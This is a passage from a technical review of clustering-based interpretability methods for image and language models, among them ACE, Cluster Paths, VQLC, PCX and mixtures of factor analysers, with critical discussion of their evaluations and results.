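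ACE resizes each segment to fill a standard input image, pads the rest with grey, and runs it through the network. Ghorbani and colleagues used Inception-V3, a classifier trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took the activations from a late layer because, they say, earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures and later ones at matching objects.

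K-means then sorts the activations into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre, at most 1,000 of the 7,250, and drops the rest as outliers. It also drops clusters whose segments come from only a few photographs, so a lawn that appears in one picture does not become a police van concept.

Finally, TCAV scores each surviving cluster's importance as the share of the class's photographs for which a small step along the cluster's concept activation vector would raise the class score. ACE therefore groups the segments around centres but measures importance with a direction.

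Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the clusters made sense to people by showing 30 participants sets of six images and asking them to pick the image that didn't belong. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts, and 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions correctly and 97% of the hand-labelled ones.

In a second test, 30 participants compared four segments from one ACE concept with four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept's segments as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They agreed much less on what to call the concept. When they described their choice in one word, an average of 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77% gave one of the two most common. For one set of segments, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

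Both tests used segments that ACE kept, those closest to the centres. The tests are good evidence that the middle of a cluster is coherent, but they don't cover the 86% or more of segments that ACE discarded. A method that assigns every patch of an image to a concept has to handle those too.

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the concepts affected the network's predictions. They assigned the segments of 1,000 new photographs to concepts by similarity and then removed the concepts from the photographs, starting with the most important. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. In another test they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified the image correctly more than 80% of the time, apparently because it could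 recognise a zebra, for example, from its stripes without its shape.

Some concepts exposed shortcuts. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images the researchers inspected contained a jersey. Other results were harder to interpret. ACE found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents these surfaces differently. K-means could instead have split the sea only because there were many segments of it.

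Later image methods, including CRAFT in 2023, replaced k-means with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each activation as a sum of several learned vectors with non-negative weights. This can represent a patch showing both feathers and water as a mixture of the two concepts, whereas k-means assigns it to only one. The sum also approximates the original activation more closely than a single centre can.

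### Recording the nearest centre at every layer

ACE clusters the activations of one layer. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) runs k-means separately at several layers and records the centroid nearest to an input's activations at each. An input that lies closest to centroid 2 in one layer, 5 in the next and 1 in the last has the path 2 → 5 → 1. The idea is that a network processes inputs with the same path in similar ways.

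Kroeger and Bindschaedler tried this on a network with a known flaw. They trained it to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, after adding a red patch to most of the cat photographs and a blue patch to most of the dog photographs. The network was 96.5% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern, but only 54% accurate when the patch colours were random, so it had learned to rely on the patches.

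They clustered four layers, using two centres in each of the first three and three in the last. Nearly all of the 10,000 pictures followed one of three paths. One path had 4,578 pictures, of which 4,576 had a blue patch. Another had 4,572, of which 4,567 had a red patch. The third had 847 pictures, with patches of many colours and almost equal numbers of cats and dogs. Someone looking through these groups would notice the patches immediately. However, this was an easy test, because the shortcut was large, obvious and responsible for almost everything the network did.

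One measure is weighted purity, the share of inputs that belong to the most common class on their path. It was 0.96 for the normal pictures and 0.54 for those with random patches. These figures are almost the same as the network's accuracy, as expected when each path leads to one prediction, so they add little information beyond it.

The other measures appear in an experiment with a network that sorts photographs of celebrities into five classes by hair colour. To measure faithfulness, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a second model, a random forest, to predict the network's output from the path alone. With five clusters in the final layer, its accuracy was 71% using that layer and 81% using the whole path. Using fifteen clusters in the final layer raised the whole-path accuracy to about 90%. The earlier layers alone gave 78%.

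These scores measure how much a path reveals about the prediction, but not whether the network uses anything like the clusters. The final layer holds the class scores, so dividing it finely enough would recover nearly every prediction whether or not the clusters matched concepts. The 78% from the earlier layers is therefore more informative. More clusters also make the paths harder to study. Kroeger and Bindschaedler measure complexity as the number of possible paths, which is the product of the cluster counts, so tripling the clusters in one layer triples the complexity.

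Kroeger and Bindschaedler measure stability by distorting an image and counting the layers in which its activation keeps the same nearest centroid. Moderate noise lowered this agreement to 90%, while accuracy was still 93%. Combining small rotations, shifts and changes of scale lowered agreement to 77% and accuracy to 90%. They suggest that a change of path could give early warning that a network is about to fail. But an activation near the boundary between two cells can change centroid after a very small move, even if the move makes no difference to the network's output, so some of the lost agreement may come from where k-means happened to put the boundaries.

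Kroeger and Bindschaedler also applied the method to a vision transformer, a larger type of image network, trained on ImageNet. They used 20 clusters in each of three layers and 100 in the last, which allowed 800,000 possible paths, but only 28,712 occurred. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the images. To name the clusters, they compared groups of images whose paths differed in only one layer and asked the language model GPT-4o-mini what set the groups apart. In the earliest of the four layers, its answers included "Cool blue hues" and "Brown wood tones".

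Rare paths also helped to identify images unlike the training data, and outperformed three other methods on most measures. This result is only weak evidence about nearest centroids, because the version tested replaced k-means with mixtures of Gaussians fitted to six summary statistics of each layer.

### Clustering words in context

In language models, researchers cluster token activations. The same word has a different activation in each sentence, so "bank" can fall into one cluster when it means the side of a river and another when it means a lender. In 2022, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used agglomerative clustering to find clusters like these in BERT, an early language model. LACOAT (latent concept attribution), a 2024 method, uses them to explain individual predictions.

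Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, rebuilt LACOAT to compare it with their own method. They dropped words that occurred fewer than five times, took up to 20 occurrences of each remaining word, and merged the activations with Ward's rule until 400 clusters were left. To explain a prediction, LACOAT uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the output, then looks up the clusters of the most important tokens. If a film review's most important word falls in a cluster with "outstanding", "fantastic" and "awesome", those words form the explanation.

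LACOAT trains a linear classifier to predict the cluster from the activation, rather than looking it up by distance. As with the linear scores in a language model's output layer, the highest-scoring cluster need not be the one with the nearest centroid.

### Learning a codebook

The number of pairwise comparisons limits LACOAT to fairly small collections of text. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement, VQLC, that avoids these comparisons. It uses vector quantisation, which replaces each activation with the nearest entry, or code, in a codebook. Aäron van den Oord and colleagues combined vector quantisation with neural network training in 2017, in a design called VQ-VAE.

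VQLC has three parts and leaves the language model unchanged. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a vector *z*, mainly by multiplying it by a learned matrix. A small nonlinear branch adds a correction, and a normalisation step standardises the result. The quantiser then finds the code *eⱼ* with the smallest squared distance to *z*, and a decoder approximates *h* from *eⱼ* alone. There are only 400 codes, and activations that share a code get the same reconstruction, so the reconstructions are more accurate when those activations are alike.

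Training minimises the sum of two losses:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + 0.25 ‖*z* − *eⱼ*‖²

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the activation and the decoder's reconstruction, *ĥ*. The commitment loss pulls the encoder's output towards its assigned code, so that the output doesn't drift back and forth between codes. Neither loss moves the codes.

A tiny change in *z* usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the reconstruction doesn't change and the encoder gets no training signal from the reconstruction loss. VQLC gets around this with a common method called the straight-through estimator, which passes the training signal from the code directly to the encoder, as if the code had not replaced *z*.

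The codes move by a running average. For each code, VQLC keeps a running count *nⱼ* and a running sum *mⱼ* of the encoder outputs assigned to it. After each batch of data it updates both:

*nⱼ* ← 0.99 *nⱼ* + 0.01 × (number of outputs assigned in this batch)

*mⱼ* ← 0.99 *mⱼ* + 0.01 × (sum of those outputs)

The new code is *mⱼ*/*nⱼ*, the running sum divided by the running count. Suppose a code sits at (1, 0) with a running count of 10, and a batch assigns it 20 outputs with an average of (3, 2). The count becomes 10.1, the sum becomes (10.5, 0.4), and the code moves to about (1.04, 0.04), or 2% of the way to the new average. With weights of 0 and 1 instead of 0.99 and 0.01, and a batch containing all the data, this would be exactly the averaging step of k-means. The main difference from k-means is that VQLC also reshapes the space while it learns the centres.

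As a result, the cells are ordinary Voronoi cells in the encoder's space, but in the language model's activation space they can have curved boundaries and may not be convex.

Some codes may never be the nearest to any encoder output, so the running average has nothing to move them towards and these dead codes stay unused. VQLC reduces the problem by spreading the starting codes as far apart as possible. If a code still goes more than 100 training steps without an assignment, VQLC moves it to one of the encoder outputs furthest from their assigned codes.

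After training, VQLC assigns every training activation to a code again and averages the encoder outputs for each code. This average is the concept vector, and the tokens assigned to the code describe the concept. In a collection of news stories, one concept contained names of baseball players, such as "Jeter" and "Ramirez", and another contained "clinical", "cancer" and "vaccine".

### Memory and time

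Yu and colleagues compared the three methods on activations from the language model Qwen as it processed film reviews. The memory figures for VQLC and k-means are for graphics processor memory, while those for LACOAT are for ordinary computer memory.

| Method | Peak memory | Time |
|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 2.54 GB at 500,000 tokens | about 9 minutes at 500,000 tokens |
| K-means | 17.52 GB at 500,000 tokens | about 7 minutes at 500,000 tokens |
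| LACOAT | 229 GB at 200,000 tokens | about 3.5 hours at 100,000 tokens |

LACOAT failed on anything larger than 200,000 tokens. This problem is inherent to the method, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. VQLC's memory advantage over k-means is less fundamental. It comes from processing the data in small batches, which some versions of k-means have also done for years. The k-means version in the test was slightly faster than VQLC.

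### Removing a concept

To test whether the concepts matter to the language model, Yu and colleagues remove them. They take the activation that the model uses for its answer, find its concept vector *v*, and subtract the part of the activation that lies along *v*:

*h* − (*h·v*/‖*v*‖²) *v*

They then measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. A bigger change is supposed to mean that the method found a concept the model relies on. The tests covered four models and three tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news stories by topic, and spotting toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset.

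The largest relative gain was on Jigsaw with Llama-2, where confidence changed by 0.123 for VQLC, 0.080 for LACOAT and 0.050 for k-means. With RoBERTa, a smaller model trained specifically for each task, the methods differed little. On film reviews, its confidence changed by 0.493 for VQLC, 0.499 for k-means and 0.484 for LACOAT. VQLC came first in seven of the 12 combinations of model and task, but four of those wins were by 0.004 or less. The three clear wins were on film reviews with Llama-2 and Qwen, and on Jigsaw with Llama-2.

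The k-means results might also be better with a different assignment rule. Yu and colleagues learned the centres with Euclidean distance but assigned new activations by cosine similarity, and the two measures can give different nearest centres for the same activation.

They also changed VQLC's settings one at a time. For news topics with RoBERTa, they halved and doubled the number of codes, raised and lowered the weight of the commitment loss, stopped reviving dead codes, started from random codes, and removed the encoder's nonlinear branch. Each change lowered the result from about 0.73 to between 0.712 and 0.720. K-means scored 0.718 on the same task, so VQLC's small lead depends on the right settings. For news topics with Qwen, random starting codes raised the result from 0.195 to 0.226, higher than any of the three methods scored in the main comparison.

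There are two reasons to interpret this removal test carefully. First, it treats the centre as a direction. Removing that direction changes an activation by the same proportion whether the activation lies beside the centre or ten times as far from the origin, so the test doesn't show that being close to the centre matters. Second, the concept vector is an average of encoder outputs, but Yu and colleagues subtract it from the original activation. The two spaces have the same number of dimensions, but a vector in one corresponds to the same direction in the other only if the encoder roughly preserves directions.

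Yu and colleagues also had three language models rank the explanations for 600 examples, 50 for each combination of model and task. VQLC had the best average rank in eight of the 12 combinations, LACOAT in three and k-means in one. The rankings did not always match the results of the removal test. For news topics with Llama-2, VQLC had the largest effect on confidence, but the judges ranked k-means much higher, at 1.19 on average against 2.08. Agreement between the judges was also lowest on that combination. The prompt told the judges to favour concepts that matched the specific content of the text, which is a different criterion from whether the explained model used those concepts. The prompt also had a field for the name of each method, so the rankings may not have been blind.

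One example from Jigsaw shows how loose the concepts can be. Qwen correctly judged the comment "I am curious how it got rated B" to be harmless. For the matching concept, k-means and LACOAT gave mostly toxic sentences. VQLC gave five sentences that were mostly harmless, but one was a stream of abuse.

### Comparing codes with sparse autoencoders

Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with existing sparse autoencoders on a newer Qwen model. For comparability, they grouped tokens by their most active autoencoder feature and averaged the activations in each group. Removing these averages changed the model's confidence less than removing VQLC's concepts did: 0.338 against 0.444 for news, 0.058 against 0.296 for film reviews, and 0.093 against 0.304 for Jigsaw.

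This comparison tests SAEs as a clustering method, which isn't how people normally use them. When Yu and colleagues switched off the five most active features directly, the change on Jigsaw was 0.327, slightly more than for VQLC. On the language model Gemma, switching off only the most active feature also had a larger effect than VQLC for news (0.197 versus 0.180). VQLC had the larger effect in most of the other comparisons, and it needed only about 400 concepts.

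### Codes between two layers

The earlier method by Garg and colleagues (June 2025) learns codes that link two layers. It takes activations from a lower layer, such as layer 8 of RoBERTa, replaces them with codes, and trains the decoder to predict the activations of a higher layer, such as layer 12. A transformer's layers pass most of their information on unchanged, so the same concept can appear in several layers. Garg and colleagues expect a single set of codes to capture such a concept once.

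The method, called CLVQ-VAE, uses the same running average and two kinds of loss as VQLC. Its encoder blends the original activation with a transformed copy, which makes up at most half of the result. During training, it picks a code at random from the five nearest, with closer codes more likely, which keeps more of the codebook in use.

The decoder receives the encoder's original output as well as the codes that replace it, so it can reconstruct the higher layer without relying entirely on the codes. Garg and colleagues intended this, so that the codes could represent broader concepts. Without the extra input, the codes did worse on their removal test in seven of nine comparisons, but better for RoBERTa on film reviews and on Jigsaw.

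The removal test used to evaluate CLVQ-VAE differs from VQLC's. It removes the direction of the most important token's code from the activation that represents the whole sentence, then measures how well a probe (a separate small classifier) can still predict the correct label. Removing CLVQ-VAE's directions reduced accuracy the most in five of 12 combinations of model and task. Agglomerative clustering did so in three, a single-layer version of CLVQ-VAE in two, and two types of SAE in one each.

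The most striking result was for RoBERTa on film reviews, where the probe's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, so removing the code reversed almost every answer. With the single-layer version, accuracy fell to 6.3%, so linking two layers made little difference here. It made much more difference on Jigsaw, where the probe's accuracy after removing the code was 61.3% for CLVQ-VAE and 90.2% for the single-layer version.

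Garg and colleagues also removed the directions of other codes, which belonged to different tokens, a control that Yu and colleagues did not report for VQLC. Removing the sentence's own code did more damage in eight of nine combinations, but removing other codes often did a lot of damage too. For news topics with RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 28.6% after they removed an unrelated code and to 9.9% after they removed the right one, so the wrong concept was enough to cause most of the loss. This may be because the activations in a layer share a large common part, which every centre then contains. The size of a change in confidence or accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a particular concept unless it is compared with the change from removing other centres.

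RoBERTa's activations for "entertainment" are better evidence that the codes depend on context. In negative film reviews, they mostly went to a code where 91% of the tokens came from negative reviews. In positive reviews, they mostly went to another code, where 97% of the tokens came from positive reviews. Grouping tokens only by spelling could not separate these uses.

Garg and colleagues also tested whether people could use the codes. They gave 14 people word clouds for 19 film reviews, without the reviews, and asked them to guess the model's verdict on each. The model was wrong on roughly half of the reviews, so knowing the right answer would not have been enough to guess its verdicts. People guessed correctly 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE's word clouds and 54% of the time with those from agglomerative clustering (chance is 50%). They were also more confident and agreed with each other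 more when using CLVQ-VAE's. Everyone judged the same 19 reviews, so the difference in accuracy is equivalent to about five reviews, and a different selection could change it considerably.

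## Regions with their own size and shape

K-means and vector quantisation measure distance the same way around every centre. This is crude because groups of activations differ in size and shape. In Llama, for example, a distance that separates two kinds of film within the film-genre region could reach well outside the region for the token "National". A group can also be long in one direction and thin in another. Gaussian mixtures allow for these differences by giving each region its own size, shape and tilt.

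### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture treats activations as points drawn from *K* bell-shaped clouds. Cloud *k* has a centroid *μₖ*, a covariance matrix *Cₖ* and a weight *πₖ*, the share of all activations that come from it. The covariance matrix records how much the cloud's points vary along each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. The squared distance from an activation *x* to the centroid becomes

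(*x* − *μₖ*)ᵀ *Cₖ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μₖ*)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. A step of a given length from the centre adds less to it in a direction where the cloud is wide than in one where it is thin.

Assignment is soft. If *N*(*x* | *μₖ*, *Cₖ*) is the density of cloud *k* at *x*, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that *x* came from that cloud:

*rₖ*(*x*) = *πₖ N*(*x* | *μₖ*, *Cₖ*) / Σⱼ *πⱼ N*(*x* | *μⱼ*, *Cⱼ*)

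This probability is the cloud's responsibility for *x*. The responsibilities add up to 1, and a hard assignment picks the largest.

Suppose two equally common clouds lie in a plane. The first has its centroid at (1, 1), with variance 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The second has its centroid at (7, 2), with variance 1 horizontally and 10 vertically. The activation (5, 2) is closer to the second centroid, with a squared Euclidean distance of 4, compared with 17 to the first. But it lies along the first cloud's long axis and off to the side of the second cloud, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.6 to the first centroid and 4 to the second. The first cloud's responsibility for the activation is about 67%.

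Like k-means, the usual fitting algorithm alternates between two steps. It computes responsibilities and then updates the clouds, with each activation contributing to every centroid in proportion to that centroid's responsibility for it. Gaussian mixtures also avoid a problem with Euclidean distance, which is that halving a coordinate can change which centre is nearest. A mixture refitted to the rescaled data can shrink its clouds by the same amount, leaving every responsibility unchanged.

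### Typical and unusual predictions

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, used Gaussian mixtures to check the predictions of image classifiers. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), clusters the relevance of concepts instead of activations. The experiments treat each channel of a layer, meaning one coordinate of its patch activations, as a concept. For each training image of a class, PCX estimates how much every channel contributed to the class score. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer according to their share in producing it.

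Each image then has a vector of relevance numbers, one per channel, and PCX fits a separate Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class. Each centroid represents a typical combination of concepts, which Dreyer and colleagues call a prediction strategy. They also call it a prototype, although PCX is a post hoc method.

To explain a new prediction, PCX finds the Gaussian with the highest density at the prediction's relevance vector and subtracts its centroid from that vector. The network used concepts with positive differences more than usual and those with negative differences less. For one picture of a flamingo, it relied more on water and less on the colour red than in a typical flamingo prediction. If the density for the whole class is low at the relevance vector, PCX flags the prediction as an outlier.

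Dreyer and colleagues ran two tests on eight classes from the same animal family, such as eight breeds of terrier. The first measured how often held-out predictions went to the right class's Gaussian, where chance would give 12.5%. The second measured how well the densities separated these eight classes from five others in the same family, on a scale where chance gives 50. The table shows results for three networks, with k-means on relevance vectors and Gaussians on activations for comparison.

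| Method | Right class (VGG-16 / ResNet-18 / EfficientNet-B0) | Outlier detection (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussians on relevance | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 |
| K-means on relevance | 55.7 / 62.8 / 66.9 | 69.0 / 76.7 / 77.6 |
| Gaussians on highest activations | 27.5 / 39.5 / 36.1 | 54.3 / 57.7 / 57.3 |

Giving regions their own shape improved results by 0.7 to 5.2 points. Replacing activations with relevance helped far more, but that comparison may favour relevance because PCX computes it for a particular class score. The relevance vector can therefore contain information about the class that the activation did not.

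Shape also mattered little for detecting images from outside the training data. On networks trained to recognise 200 bird species, the Gaussian version of PCX averaged 98.0 on the same 0 to 100 scale, and plain Euclidean distance to the centroid averaged 97.1. The best of three rival methods averaged 92.0. On networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two more general collections, one of the rivals did slightly better than PCX on average.

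The centroids also helped find faults in the training data. For ImageNet's "carton" class, the most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole picture. With more centroids per class, pictures of cats sitting in cartons got their own centroid, where cat features counted towards "carton". The "tiger cat" class had centroids for actual tigers. Dreyer and colleagues found that adding centroids reveals more of these groups but makes the centroids less stable when refitted on different parts of the data.

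A prediction close to a centroid is typical but can still be unsound. VGG-16 labelled a blurry picture from an unrelated collection a "Windsor tie", and PCX classified it as normal. Many training pictures for that class have low resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with ties. Someone therefore has to inspect the centroids before treating closeness to them as a sign that a prediction is safe.

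*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) adapts PCX to networks that mark flooded areas or detect cars in images. The adapted method fits the mixture to the training samples' relevance vectors, compares each new prediction with the nearest centroid, and labels the prediction as ordinary or an outlier.

Dreyer and colleagues note that the covariance estimates become unstable with few data points. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so a full covariance matrix contains 131,328 separate numbers, and ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class to estimate them from.

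### Mixtures of factor analysers

The problem is worse in language models. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a full covariance matrix would need about 8.4 million numbers for each region. A mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s, needs far fewer because it assumes that the points in a region vary mainly along a few directions:

*x* = *μₖ* + *Wₖz* + *ε*

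Here *z* is a list of *R* numbers drawn from independent standard bell curves. The matrix *Wₖ* has *R* columns, called loadings, which turn those numbers into movement away from the centroid. The noise *ε* is independent for each coordinate, and the diagonal matrix *Ψ* holds its variances. Since *z* and the noise are independent, their contributions to the covariance add up:

*Cₖ* = *WₖWₖᵀ* + *Ψ*

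With *R* = 10, each region of Llama's activations needs 40,960 loading numbers, and all regions share the same *Ψ*. In the two-cloud example, the first cloud fits this form with a single loading, (3, 0), and noise of variance 1 in both coordinates. The horizontal variance is then 3² + 1 = 10, and the vertical variance is 1.

Assignment again uses responsibilities, and an activation then splits into the region's centroid and a local offset from it. The best estimate of the local coordinates is

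*ẑ* = (*I* + *WₖᵀΨ*⁻¹*Wₖ*)⁻¹ *WₖᵀΨ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μₖ*)

where *I* is the identity matrix. For the activation (5, 2) and the first cloud, *ẑ* is 1.2, so the offset is 1.2 × (3, 0) = (3.6, 0). Centroid plus offset gives (4.6, 1), and the model treats the remaining (0.4, 1) as noise. If several regions have a substantial responsibility, the reconstruction is the average of their versions, weighted by responsibility.

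The offset has a definite meaning within the model, but the individual loadings do not. Suppose a region in three dimensions has the loadings (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Replacing them with (√2, √2, 0) and (√2, −√2, 0) produces exactly the same cloud. In general, for any rotation *Q*,

(*WₖQ*)(*WₖQ*)ᵀ = *WₖQQᵀWₖᵀ* = *WₖWₖᵀ*

so the data cannot favour one set of axes over another. They determine only the subspace that the loadings span, which is the flat sheet through the centroid along which the activations mainly vary.

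Single loadings can still look meaningful. When Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards the centroid of the film-genre region, the model favoured words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "novel". One loading favoured "fantasy" and "realms", another "television" and "series", and a third "detective" and "espionage". A different rotation would give three other lists for the same region, so Shafran and colleagues present these lists only as qualitative evidence.

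### Fitting regions to two language models

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 MFAs, covering two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B at three sizes, from about 1,000 to 32,000 regions. The layers lie about a third and two thirds of the way through each model, and every region has ten loadings. The researchers ran K-means on 4 million activations to get the starting centroids. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centroids, loadings, noise and weights together, aiming to make the training data as probable as possible under the MFA. The training data were 100 million activations from The Pile, a large text collection.

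They also tried two other starting points. Starting from randomly chosen activations took 26,136 training steps, slightly fewer than the 28,008 from k-means, but the final model fitted the activations less well. Starting from random positions took 38,880 steps and often ended in a poor solution, with the centroids all about equally far apart. The result therefore depends on where the centroids start, and starting from k-means keeps some of the dependence on Euclidean distance that the mixture is meant to avoid.

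Even in the largest MFAs, most of Llama's regions were broad, covering a theme rather than just a particular token. Variation was more often syntactic within narrow regions, such as differences in letter case or punctuation, and more often semantic within broad ones. The first finding is more reliable, because three people agreed perfectly on which of 29 regions were broad. When people labelled 58 loadings as semantic or syntactic, their agreement averaged only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the labels describe axes that could have been rotated.

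A single region often covers only part of a concept. Separate regions for happiness and surprise, for instance, lie near each other in a neighbourhood of emotions. To measure how common this is, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the MFAs with 8,000 regions and had GPT-5-mini compare each one with the three regions with the nearest centroids. At least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%, which works out to about 39% of all neighbours. They do not report how often randomly paired regions would be judged to share a theme, so it is hard to know how much of the sharing is due to closeness.

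*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering known concepts from activations, fits an MFA with 9,000 regions but, for each concept, uses only the region that best matches its labelled examples. This puts MFA at a disadvantage if concepts often extend over several regions.

### How well regions describe activations

Shafran and colleagues measured how accurately each method reconstructed 10 million activations from Wikipedia text. Replacing each activation with its nearest k-means centroid gave a squared error 1.3 to 1.5 times that of an MFA with the same number of regions, so the MFA's offsets recover a substantial part of what is lost by using centroids alone.

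Their figures show exceptions to their conclusion that SAEs were more accurate than MFA in every setting. In Gemma's earlier layer, the SAE's error was 0.592, against 0.800 for the largest MFA, but in the later layer the largest MFA was slightly better, at 4.477 against 4.595. In Llama's earlier layer, all three MFAs had errors of 0.004 or 0.005, while the SAE's was 0.023. Even k-means with 1,000 centres had an error of 0.007 there, so the SAE was probably a poor fit for that layer.

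MFA has a more basic limit when an activation combines several independent factors. Suppose an object's colour contributes (2, 0) to an activation and its shape contributes (0, 2), making the activation (2, 2). A mixture with one region at (2, 0) and another at (0, 2) can only average them, giving (1, 1) or another point on the line between them. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) makes this argument and reports a test of MFA on a vision model. MFA's reconstructions explained about 38% of the variation in individual blocks of directions, and overall accuracy levelled off at about 47%.

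A mixture could place a separate region at (2, 2), but it would need one for every combination of colour and shape. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) likewise argues that methods that cover activation space with reference points lose the separate factors, because each point represents one combination of them.

### Comparing interpretability

The most striking result in favour of MFA is that a person can interpret much more of an activation when it is split up by MFA than by an SAE. Shafran and colleagues split 50 activations for each method into parts. MFA splits an activation into a centroid and an offset, while an SAE splits it into all the active directions, each multiplied by its weight. They scored each activation by dividing the total length of its interpretable parts by the total length of all its parts. The average score was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for the SAEs.

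However, the two methods faced different tests. An SAE direction counted as interpretable if a language model judged its published description relevant to the token in its context. An MFA centroid also had a written description, but the offset did not need one. Graduate students compared the activations with the most similar local coordinates to those with the most different ones in the same region. The offset passed if the similar activations shared a concept that was weak or absent in the others.

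The offset's test is a reasonable way to find out whether position within a region means something. But the offset passes if similar activations have something in common, while an SAE direction passes only if its description, written in advance from other text, fits this particular token. An SAE direction could therefore fail because its description is poor, even if the activations that use it strongly have something in common.

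The score also treats the methods differently because it depends on length. If a centroid is three times as long as the offset, MFA scores at least 0.75 whenever the centroid passes, even if the offset is meaningless. Centroids are likely to be long, because they include whatever all the activations in a layer have in common. The figures show that MFA gives a reader two things to interpret instead of dozens, but not that its parts are three times as interpretable as those of an SAE.

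### Locating what a model uses

A description of an activation can make sense to people without identifying anything the model uses. Shafran and colleagues tested for this with MIB, a benchmark in which a method must find the part of an activation that holds a particular piece of information. In a typical test, researchers take that part from the model's activation for Tokyo and insert it into the activation for Paris. If the part holds the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia.

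Three of the tasks come from a dataset called RAVEL and concern the continent, country and language of a place. The fourth, MCQA, concerns which position in a list of multiple-choice options holds the answer. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2 | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
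| Gemma-2 | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2 | MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions along which activations vary most. DBM uses the benchmark's training examples to choose which parts of an activation to exchange, and DAS uses them to learn the directions themselves. MFA and the SAEs find their parts without labels but still use DBM to choose which ones to exchange.

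MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five. It beat PCA on every task except Llama's MCQA, where PCA scored 74.3 and MFA 70.5. DAS was best on every task except the two about continents, where MFA was ahead by 1.5 points in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama.

For this benchmark, Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs on the benchmark's own training examples instead of using the large MFAs trained on The Pile. They used 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best settings. The SAEs were trained on general text, so part of MFA's advantage may come from its more relevant training data. Results also differ widely between layers, which the best scores don't show. On the continent task, MFA scored only 56.0 in Gemma's layer 8, where the SAE scored 66.7.

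Two further experiments compared the roles of centroids and offsets. When DBM could choose only centroids in Gemma, the RAVEL scores barely changed (86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country), but the MCQA score fell from 80 to 39. Shafran and colleagues conclude that an activation's region holds the information about places, while the position of the right answer depends on variation within regions.

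The other experiment replaced the mixture with a single factor analysis, which has one centre and one set of loadings for all activations. The single factor analysis did as well as MFA on RAVEL. The information about places can therefore be recovered either from a set of centroids or from a few directions that apply everywhere, so success on these tasks is not evidence that the model stores it as regions.

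On MCQA, the single factor analysis scored 35.0 in Gemma and 34.8 in Llama. Shafran and colleagues take this as support for local regions, but PCA, which also uses one set of directions for the whole space, scored 77.9 and 74.3. The single factor analysis had at most 50 loadings, as many as one MFA region, so it may have scored poorly because it had too few directions.

### Steering towards a centroid

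Steering tests a centroid more directly, by moving an activation towards it and observing what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues replace the activation *x* with

(1 − *α*)*x* + *αμₖ*

where *α* lies between 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.25, the activation moves a quarter of the way to the centroid. They steer SAEs in the usual way, by adding a multiple of a direction to the activation.

The experiment tested 250 randomly chosen centroids or directions per method and layer. For each one, the model continued the words "I think that" eight times at each of 15 steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2, both for how well they matched the intended concept and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings (an average that is low if either rating is low) at the best strength.

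MFA scored higher than the SAEs in most settings. In Gemma its median score was about twice as high, and in Llama about a third higher on average, with weaker results in the earlier layer. It also scored higher than most results for difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between average activations with and without a concept. Larger MFAs did not consistently steer better than smaller ones.

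MFA's gain came from stronger concepts, though its fluency was slightly lower. In Gemma's earlier layer, its fluency ratings averaged 0.84 to 0.87, compared with 0.97 for the SAEs. Each method also had its own concepts and descriptions, so MFA may have scored higher partly because its concepts were easier to write about or its descriptions were more accurate.

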